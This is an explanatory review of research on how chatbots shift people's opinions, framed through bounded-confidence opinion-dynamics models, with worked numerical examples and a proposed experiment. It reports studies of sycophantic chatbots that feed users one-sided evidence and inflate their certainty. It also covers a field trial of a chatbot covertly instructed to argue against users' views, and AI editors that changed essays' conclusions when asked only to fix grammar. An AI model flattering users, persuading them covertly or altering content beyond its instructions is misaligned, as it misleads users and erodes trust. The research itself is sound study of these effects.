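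With a fixed bound, Karl's friends would only need to bring him a little above 0.20 for the chatbot to influence him, but now they would have to bring him above 0.425. A very active chatbot could therefore lose its influence over people like Karl before their friends had time to draw them closer to its position. It could, however, move unusually far from Jana's position and still influence her. If the company changed the chatbot's position to 0.90, she would be 0.49 away but still within range, whereas with a fixed bound of 0.3 the chatbot would no longer influence her.

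This rule assumes that people become more open to a source whenever it changes their opinion, which doesn't fit the experiments well. Walter's persuading bot changed more opinions than the control bot, but people trusted it less. Hruschka and Appel's two styles affected opinions similarly but had very different effects on people's willingness to return. How open people remain to a chatbot probably depends on how the conversation felt, as well as on whether it changed their opinion.

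Under a different rule, chatbots could make people less open to one another. In a model by Weisbuch and colleagues, which Li and colleagues describe, a person's bound is proportional to the standard deviation of the opinions they have encountered. Suppose a chatbot always expresses the average of the opinions that someone hears from other people. If it accounts for 10% of their conversations, their bound shrinks by about 5%, and if it accounts for 60%, by about 37%. The person would then be less open to everyone, including friends who had never used the chatbot. Testing either rule would require repeated conversations over weeks or months, but the chatbot experiments by Walter and by Hruschka and Appel gave each person only one.

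## Do a person and a chatbot move toward each other?

Besides a limit on distance, the DW rule assumes that both participants in a meeting close the same share of the gap between their opinions and then keep their new opinions. Two friends arguing about a tax might roughly fit these assumptions, but experiments suggest that a person and a chatbot don't. The chatbot often moves further than the person in a single conversation, but only the person carries any of the change into later conversations with others.

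### Both sides of the same debate

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how far the person and the chatbot each moved. They recruited 266 US adults and gave each person one of 50 disputed topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Participants rated their agreement on a 9-point scale and explained their view in writing. The researchers later compressed the scale to 5 points.

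Participants were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The control group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. The second group debated GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against the participant's view. The third group debated the same model with personal details added to its instructions, including the participant's age, education, one-sentence self-description and own reasons. Debates lasted at least ten minutes and five messages.

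The instructions set the chatbot's starting position. To find its final position, the researchers gave the model the whole conversation and had it rate its own agreement on the same scale the participants used.

People's ratings changed by 0.87 points on average after a debate with the standard chatbot and by 0.75 after reading the statement, a difference well within chance. The chatbot's rating changed by 1.19 points, usually toward neutral but not over to the participant's side. The average gap between the person's and the chatbot's ratings fell from 3.46 points to 1.71. In 89 of the 166 debates across both chatbot groups, the gap narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 it narrowed mainly because the person moved. The chatbots in Bisbee and colleagues' audit also did most of the shifting, though with simulated users.

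Jiang and colleagues conclude that personal details made both the chatbot and the people shift more. The chatbot's average change rose from 1.19 to 1.48 points, and people's from 0.87 to 0.93. But these groups had only 84 and 82 people. Judging from the published averages and spreads, the chatbot's extra 0.29 points has a standard error of about 0.17, and the people's extra 0.06 has one of about 0.19, so both differences could easily be chance.

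Some of the chatbot's movement may have been a drift back toward GPT-4o's usual answers rather than a response to the person. It had to defend whichever side the participant opposed, which must often have been a side it wouldn't normally take. The kind of argument people used made little difference. The chatbot shifted after 41% of messages that used logic and 40% of those that told a personal story.

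Participants noticed only part of the convergence. In the standard group, the gap between the two positions closed by 44% of the scale's length, but participants' ratings of how similar the positions were rose by only 29%. Someone could therefore mistake a chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion when it came partly from their own arguments.

### Turning the result into m

Dividing each side's average movement by the initial gap gives a rough compromise parameter m for each. For the standard chatbot it is

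1.19 / 3.46 = 0.34

The value for people depends on what counts as influence. The gap shrank by 1.75 points, and the chatbot's own movement explains at most 1.19 of them. People must therefore have moved at least 0.56 points toward the chatbot on average, which gives

0.56 / 3.46 = 0.16

This is more than the main comparison suggests, because that comparison treats a step away from the chatbot the same as a step toward it and subtracts the changes of people who had also just read an opposing argument. Counting only the 0.12 points that debating added to reading gives a share of 0.12/3.46, or about 0.04.

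These values depend on treating a whole debate as one meeting and assuming that everyone closes the same share of the gap, however far apart they are. They also depend on a model's rating of its own agreement meaning the same as a person's, which is doubtful. As round numbers, 0.1 for the person and 0.3 for the chatbot are reasonable for a debate of this kind.

### What the next user meets

Jiang and colleagues set the chatbot's position anew for each participant, so one person's arguments could not affect the next person's conversation. Deployed chatbots mostly work the same way. A shift in a chatbot's position usually lasts until the conversation ends or, if the chatbot has memory, for as long as it retains what that user said.

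Suppose Lea is at 0.80, a chatbot starts at 0.40, and there is no confidence bound. In a conversation, Lea moves 0.1 of the way toward the chatbot, and the chatbot moves 0.3 of the way toward her. After one conversation, Lea is at 0.76 and the chatbot is at 0.52. If Max starts a conversation a moment later, his also starts with the chatbot at 0.40.

Where Lea's opinion ends up depends on whether the chatbot has memory. Without memory, it starts every conversation with her at 0.40, so her opinion moves to 0.724, then 0.692, and eventually 0.40. If it instead resumes from its last position, the two keep moving closer until they meet at 0.70. A chatbot that shifts toward its user within each conversation can therefore still bring the user all the way to its starting opinion, but only if it resets between conversations.

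### How far a persuasive chatbot moves people

Much larger experiments have measured only how far people move, using chatbots instructed to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points toward the chatbot's position, and those who had initially disagreed moved 15.2 points.

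GPT-4o moved people 41% more by talking with them than with a 200-word message. Reading the message still produced about 70% of the effect of talking, which helps explain why Jiang and colleagues found so little difference between their debating and reading groups. Personalization added less than half a point.

Chatbots had less effect on the choice between two famous candidates than on a state ballot proposal. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached at least 10 points, probably because fewer people had a settled view. *AI chatbots can effectively sway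 voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that shifts of that size were also common among voters who opposed the chatbot's side.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that newer AI models were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders they tested, including debating champions and professional canvassers. The models' lead over the debaters was 4.6 points. But when limited to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Their advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply in one conversation. So m depends on the partner as well as on the person being persuaded.

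For opponents in the 2025 experiments, m is similar to its value in Jiang and colleagues' debates. If the opponents started between 0 and 50 and the chatbot argued for 100, the gap was between 50 and 100 points, so a shift of 15.2 points implies an m between 0.15 and 0.30.

### How much of the change lasts

Most of the change fades. After a month, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 experiments, and about a third remained in Lin and colleagues' study. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

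Under the DW rule, by contrast, people keep every change in opinion until another meeting alters it. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people are always pulled back toward their first opinion, better fits the way these changes fade. A modeller could also lower m to count only the part of the change that lasts. If about a seventh lasts, as in the 2026 follow-up, an m of 0.2 becomes about 0.03.

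Repeated conversations might make up for some of the loss, though Hackenburg and colleagues list their effect as an open question. As an illustration, suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 9.4 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives each month. The total then levels off at 9.4/(1 − 0.4), or about 16 points.

Chatbots can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour such as signing real petitions, in experiments with 14,779 UK adults. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on opinions and effects on actions can be uncorrelated, and the parameter m describes only opinions.

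### Why ordinary use should give a smaller m

Persuasion experiments remove much of what limits a chatbot's influence in everyday life. Researchers choose the topic, tell the chatbot which position to persuade people of, and have people talk to it when they might otherwise avoid it or leave. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily keep up the long, fact-filled conversations that were most persuasive.

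An ordinary chatbot also adapts to its user, so the user has a smaller gap to close. If k is again the slope of the chatbot's answers against the user's opinion, the user moves m(1 − k) of the distance to the chatbot's common position. With m = 0.2, a chatbot that sticks to its assigned side (k = 0) moves the user 20% of the way. A chatbot with a slope of 0.6 moves the same user 8% of the way, even if its arguments are just as convincing.

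*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which 935 registered US voters had five exchanges with one of three chatbots. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade, but participants still had to talk about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such exchanges can shift political views.

### When the chatbot simply agrees

Under averaging, a chatbot that agrees with its user has no effect, because any average of 0.70 and 0.70 is 0.70. In reality, agreement might make a user at 0.70 surer of that opinion or move them to 0.80.

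*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased. The increase in extremity and certainty came from the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts, whereas their validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

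Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how one-sided evidence could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Someone tells a chatbot their guess and asks for more evidence. The chatbot picks examples that fit the guess, but the person takes them for a fair sample of the world. By Bayes' rule, the person's new belief in any guess is proportional to

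old belief × probability of the example if that guess is true

Because the chatbot keeps choosing examples that are likely if the person's guess is true, the person's confidence in that guess approaches certainty even if it is wrong.

The average belief across many such people doesn't change. Suppose 100 people are undecided between two explanations. Fifty happen to ask about the first and fifty about the second, and the chatbot confirms whichever one each person mentions. Half become nearly sure of the first explanation and half of the second, so the average belief in the first is still 50%. The average also stays the same in a DW population, but opinions there draw together instead of moving toward opposite extremes.

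The average stays constant only if people mention each explanation in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If everyone leaned 60% toward the first explanation and asked only about that one, the average would climb toward 100%.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by having 557 people play a number game. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received new sequences from GPT-5.1 and guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guessed something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two.

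| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Another version had instructions to praise participants but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that the selection of evidence matters more than flattery. But because every participant used a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether people would have become just as confident without one. Guessing the rule in a number game also has little in common with holding a political conviction.

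### Evidence against a push to extremes

A broader experiment found that ordinary chatbots, though sycophantic, bring people's decisions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided with no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or an especially sycophantic one.

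The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Extra sycophancy weakened this convergence but didn't reverse it. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

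Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so they still take in the useful information. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. Participants also rated the especially sycophantic chatbot as less useful than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the preference that Rathje and colleagues found, because people may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that challenges them, yet not want ever more agreement.

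The two sets of experiments differ in what they compare. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, and only the versions made more sycophantic or more disagreeable sometimes shifted attitudes. The political topics were also highly polarized, while many of the 30 tasks were unfamiliar decisions on which people had more to learn. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that one interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this research compared sycophantic AI with an AI designed not to be sycophantic, so it doesn't show how using an ordinary chatbot compares with using none.

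The evidence so far is against assuming that ordinary chatbots push people toward extremes. There is a better case that they affect how certain people are. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people became more confident in their decisions even as those decisions moved closer together. A model that records only positions would show the convergence but not the rise in confidence.

### A better rule for conversations with chatbots

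These findings suggest three changes to the DW rule. The person and the chatbot get separate shares, the chatbot resets between users, and each person has a certainty, q, from 0 (completely open) to 1 (immovable). If x is the person's opinion and y is the position the chatbot expresses, a conversation changes them as follows:

x becomes x + m_p(1 − q)(y − x)

y becomes y + m_b(x − y)

Here m_p is the share of the gap that a completely open person closes, and m_b is the share the chatbot closes. Before the next user arrives, y returns to the chatbot's usual position, h. A chatbot with memory would instead keep a separate y for each user.

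Certainty then changes according to what the person heard:

after mostly supporting evidence, q becomes q + e(1 − q)

after mostly opposing evidence, q becomes (1 − f)q

The speeds e and f lie between 0 and 1. In the number game, contradicting people's guesses lowered their confidence about twice as much as confirming them raised it, so f should perhaps be larger than e. When two people meet, the ordinary DW rule applies, except that each person's m is multiplied by their own 1 − q. The rule has no outward push, but a modeller could add one for chatbots designed to flatter.

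Separate shares alone shift the average opinion toward whichever side moves less. When Lea at 0.80 talked with the chatbot at 0.40, with q = 0 and shares of 0.1 and 0.3, they ended at 0.76 and 0.52. Their average opinion rose from 0.60 to 0.64, toward Lea's side.

Resetting the chatbot to 0.40 reverses the direction and leaves the sum at 1.16, lower than at the start. The reset erases the chatbot's movement but not Lea's, so updating is one-sided and the average opinion among people drifts toward h. With memory, the weighted sum m_b × x + m_p × y stays constant as long as Lea's certainty stays at 0. This is why she and the chatbot met at 0.70, much closer to her starting point than to the chatbot's.

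A change in certainty doesn't affect the average opinion until people talk with one another. Suppose Max is at 0.40 and Nina at 0.60, with m = 0.2. If both are completely open, they converge on 0.50. If a chatbot has agreed with Nina until her certainty reached 0.5, she closes only 0.1 of the gap at each meeting while Max closes 0.2, and they converge on about 0.53. A chatbot that never disagrees with anyone could therefore shift the average by making some people harder to persuade than others. If it made everyone equally certain, the average would stay the same and agreement would take longer. The experiments measured how sure people felt after talking with a chatbot, but not whether they then moved less toward their friends' opinions, so this effect remains a prediction.

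## What has been observed in groups that include both people and AI?

Researchers have only recently begun to set up groups in which people and AI systems respond to each other over several rounds. Such groups are needed to test whether a chatbot's influence spreads when its users talk with one another, because experiments on pairs can't show this.

### People and Grok in one network

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a 5-by-5 grid. Each position held a written answer to the question of whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. At the start, the answers were yes in the upper half and no in the lower half.

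In each of eight rounds, a participant at each position read that position's last answer and those of its immediate neighbours. The participant chose the answer the group would most likely agree with, then rewrote it to fit the group's views better. A new person took over each position every round, so the human-only network needed 200 people. Grok took half of the turns in the mixed network and all of them in the Grok-only networks. The researchers didn't tell people which answers came from Grok.

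Another AI model labelled each answer as yes (1), neutral (0) or no (−1). Polarization in this study is the variance of these labels, which is close to 1 at the start and would be 0 if all the labels matched. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each position's label and the average of its neighbours' labels. A high value means neighbouring positions tend to have similar answers.

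| Network | Runs | Final polarization | Correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok-only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half human, half Grok | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The mixed network ended with the least polarization, and its "no" answers disappeared, but it did not reach full agreement. With only "yes" and neutral answers left, the variance can't exceed 0.25, and the observed variance of 0.20 implies about 7 "yes" and 18 neutral answers, or the reverse. The remaining answers were also more clustered than those in the other networks.

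Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI participants may bridge opposing views, for example by writing statements that combine them. But they call their results preliminary, and they ran each network that included people only once, which is very little evidence. The published confidence interval for the 21 Grok-only runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. If the other networks vary as much, a difference of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

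The set-up also differs from a population with one very active chatbot. Grok held half of the positions, and each had the same small number of neighbours and one turn per round as a person's, so the network had no hub. Because people judged what the group would accept and took part only once, the experiment measured how answers changed as they were passed on, not whether anyone changed their mind. A question about red meat may also divide people less than a political one, which is partly why Gaubert and colleagues chose it.

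The wording of the instructions clearly affected polarization. In another 21 Grok-only runs, the instructions asked for Grok's own opinion instead of the group's likely view, and polarization ended at 0.57 instead of 0.36. The gap opened after the fourth round. The human participants were all told to look for the group's view, so the wording may also explain some of the agreement in their networks.

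### Raising the share of AI participants

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of AI participants in smaller steps. Each group had 24 members, who met in random pairs for 40 rounds. In every round, each member of a pair described the same abstract shape, then saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. All the AI participants ran on the same Qwen model.

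The table shows how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round. The middle column, calculated from the group sizes, gives the share of a person's meetings that were with AI.

| AI share of the group | AI share of a person's meetings | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 13% | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 35% | 0.534 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.594 |
| 75% | 78% | 0.725 |

A few AI participants slightly increased agreement, a larger minority reduced it, and a large majority restored it. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to who adapted to whom. The AI participants started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. When there were only three AI participants, they tended to move toward the people's wording. When they made up a third of the group or more, people moved further toward the AI's wording than the AI did toward theirs, but in the middle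 range neither side adapted enough for the group to agree.

Of the two groups with the highest agreement, the one with few AI participants described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while the one with a large AI majority listed triangles and squares. People in groups with more AI participants also said they agreed less with the final description, even though they had come to use it.

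Chen and colleagues also varied how stubborn the AI participants were while keeping them at a third of the group. Telling the AI participants to hold on to their own descriptions lowered final similarity by 9.6% but gave them more influence over the content. This resembles the models with fixed hubs, where a hub whose opinion never changes can gain influence and still prevent agreement.

This experiment comes closest to varying a chatbot's activity. If all the AI participants count as one node because they share a model, that node accounts for 13% to 78% of a person's meetings. The low end is near ChatGPT's estimated share of its users' conversations. But the number of people fell from 21 to 6 as the node's share rose, and each AI participant adapted to its own partners. The participant counts also imply that only one group was tested at each AI share, so the dip at intermediate shares needs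 to be replicated. And agreeing on a name for a shape is easier than agreeing on a tax, because nobody has a reason to prefer one name.

People may also react differently to AI when discussing opinions. *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2025) reports debates among six people, six AI agents, or three of each. The agents stayed on topic better than people did and made all participants more productive, but people found them less convincing and less confident than other humans.

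### AI that helps people talk to one another

An AI can also help a group without being a member. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people. Participants wrote their opinions on a social or political issue. One language model drafted statements for the whole group, and another predicted how strongly each person would endorse them. Participants then criticized the chosen statement, and the mediator revised it.

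Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups became less divided after AI mediation, but not after discussion without a mediator.

In later experiments, AI had a looser role as a facilitator of live discussion and had less effect on agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide a charity budget. Facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement, although participants preferred it and the AI measurably steered the discussions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports that an AI facilitator mainly affected which information entered a discussion, not how the group used it. Tessler's mediator may have increased agreement more because it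 gave people a specific statement to accept or improve.

An AI mediator differs from a participant in ways that favour agreement. It receives everyone's opinions before it writes anything, its task is to find a statement that people will endorse, and everyone reads the result, however far it is from their own view. This makes it similar to the theoretical aggregator that everyone listens to. An ordinary chatbot talks with one person at a time and isn't tasked with finding a statement that a group will endorse.

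Endorsing a shared statement is a weaker form of agreement than holding the same opinion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. Tessler and colleagues found that people's own views often converged, but a group could approve a statement without its members changing their opinions.

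AI can change who talks with whom even when opinions hardly change. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 711 people discussed political topics in small chat rooms over four three-minute rounds and could switch rooms between rounds. Some received AI-written messages that firmly supported their own view, while others received messages that also acknowledged the views of the people in the room.

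Rooms became more mixed when messages acknowledged others. The correlation between the opinions of people who shared a room fell by 0.135, on a scale from −1 to 1. Messages that only supported the user's view didn't significantly change this correlation, but the average opinions of rooms moved further apart than they did without AI. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated opinion, so the rooms changed mainly because people moved between them. In a bounded-confidence model, more mixed rooms would preserve the contacts through which opinions could later converge.

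The suggestions also led people to send more messages, up to 38% more when the suggestions supported their own view and up to 20% more with the other kind. Some people used the suggestions much more than others, so an AI can add to the inequality in activity that Li and Porter studied even if it is not a node itself.

### Networks made only of language models

Networks made up only of language models are much cheaper to run than mixed groups, so researchers have studied them in more detail. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* reports agreement in discussions among 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The DeGroot model predicted the speed of convergence well, but its forecasts of whether the agents would end up for, against or neutral were right 32% of the time, about the same as guessing. The discussions tended to drift against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism,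 whichever side had the majority at the start.

Other models don't always behave this way. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), 100 LLM agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Half began in strong agreement and half in strong disagreement. Llama agents left these extremes and mostly moved toward agreement when they often met agents from the other side. Gemma agents barely moved in any network until the researchers told them how their neighbours' opinions were distributed.

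Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, checked how much of the convergence came from interaction. They ran groups of 25 agents on topics such as abortion and immigration, then ran the same agents alone, each seeing only its own earlier replies. The variance in the solitary agents' opinions fell by 44% on average. In the groups it fell by between 70% and 86%, depending on the network. The groups ended with less varied opinions than the solitary agents in 98 of 108 runs.

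The agreement was rarely a compromise. In 53 runs, every agent with a stance ended on the same side, and groups were on average further from neutral than at the start. Under the DW rule, by contrast, two camps of equal size that reach agreement end up midway between their starting positions.

How widely opinions vary can also be a poor indicator of how separate the camps are. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of societies of 100 language-model agents. Opinions varied more in societies with more varied personalities, but members were less separated into camps. In Gaubert and colleagues' mixed network, by contrast, opinions varied little but clustering was strong.

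These results can't replace studies of networks that include people. A language model's opinions can converge even without any interaction, and agents that share a model also share its leanings, so a simulated society may agree for reasons that don't apply to people. Mixed groups also may not fall between human-only and AI-only groups. Gaubert and colleagues' mixed network ended with less polarization than either the human-only or the Grok-only network, and agreement in Chen and colleagues' groups rose, fell and rose again as the AI share grew. Averaging human-only and AI-only results couldn't produce either pattern, though neither is well established.

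### Evidence from everyday use

The most direct evidence would come from a trial that gives some people a chatbot and others none, then compares the spread of opinions in each group. No such trial appears to exist yet, nor does a survey that follows the same people long enough to show whether chatbot use narrows or widens the spread.

The closest evidence comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 US voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one version had instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other had no such instructions.

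The hidden arguments moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot argued against both supporters and opponents, so it should have drawn opinions together. If everyone moved by the average amount, the spread of opinions would shrink by about 3%.

The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. That range is too narrow to show what effect a very active persuader would have. Because everyone used a chatbot, the experiment also can't show how ordinary use compares with none.

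Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. If other chatbots are similar, they are much less active on disputed questions than their total traffic suggests.

### Similar wording and similar opinions

There is more evidence that AI makes people's writing alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made wording more uniform while the core content stayed the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research abstracts now carry fainter traces of their authors' native languages. Neither result implies that people agree more, because two people can use the same phrases to argue for and against a tax. In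 an opinion model, they would stay as far apart as before.

AI can change the position a text expresses. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use an AI model, about half relied on it heavily. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. The heavy users also felt their essays were less in their own voice.

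The heavy users chose to rely on the AI, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test with 86 essays about self-driving cars, which students had written before ChatGPT existed. Three AI models revised the same drafts that the students had revised themselves. The students' changes were small and varied, while the AI's were larger and mostly shifted the essays toward support for self-driving cars. Some AI edits changed an essay's conclusion even when the model was told only to correct the grammar.

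Similar shifts may already affect real decisions. A detection tool classified 21% of the peer reviews for a major AI conference in 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI-generated and human reviews of the same papers and found that scores in the AI-generated reviews were one point higher on average. Some of the gap could come from differences between reviewers who use AI and those who don't.

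AI edits to people's writing can influence readers even if the writers' own opinions stay the same, as in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model of edited posts. If AI makes many people's texts more neutral, the population will also look more moderate than it is, and researchers who measure opinions from online text could mistake the editing for real agreement.

### An experiment that varies the AI's activity

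No published experiment appears to vary how often an AI interacts with the members of a human network while keeping everything else the same. Gaubert and colleagues changed the share of positions that AI held, and Chen and colleagues replaced people with AI participants. Both changes also altered the human part of the group.

A better test could use networks of 24 people who all use the same chatbot. Each person would have, in random order, eight conversations with other members about a disputed question and twelve with the chatbot. The networks would differ only in how many of the chatbot conversations were about the disputed question: none, one, four or all twelve. The rest would be about something unrelated, such as travel plans. The chatbot would then account for 0%, 11%, 33% or 60% of each person's conversations about the question. This range includes both ChatGPT's estimated share and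 that of the imaginary hub with half of a network's weight, and people would talk with each other equally often in every network.

In the simplest version, the chatbot would hold a fixed position. Other networks could use a chatbot that adapts to each user, to test whether it acts as one node or many. Participants would privately rate their opinion and their certainty before and after every conversation. These ratings would show how far each side moves and whether people stop changing their opinion when the other side's is too far from their own. At the end, the researchers would pair people from different opinion groups. If neither person's opinion moved, the network would have fragmented. Participants would repeat the ratings a month later to show whether the changes last.

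The experiment would need many networks, because people in the same network influence one another, so they aren't independent observations. If polarization varies between networks as much as it did in the Grok-only runs, detecting a difference of 0.25 with 80% probability would take about 23 networks for each level of activity. Testing four levels would require roughly 2,200 people, fewer than Velez and colleagues recruited.

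The results could help distinguish between the main theories. If people have a confidence bound, meaning they ignore opinions too far from their own, the busiest chatbot with a fixed opinion should sometimes fail to persuade a group that a less active one would have persuaded. If influence keeps growing with the distance between opinions, as it did in Takács and colleagues' experiments, more contact with the chatbot should only bring people's opinions together faster.
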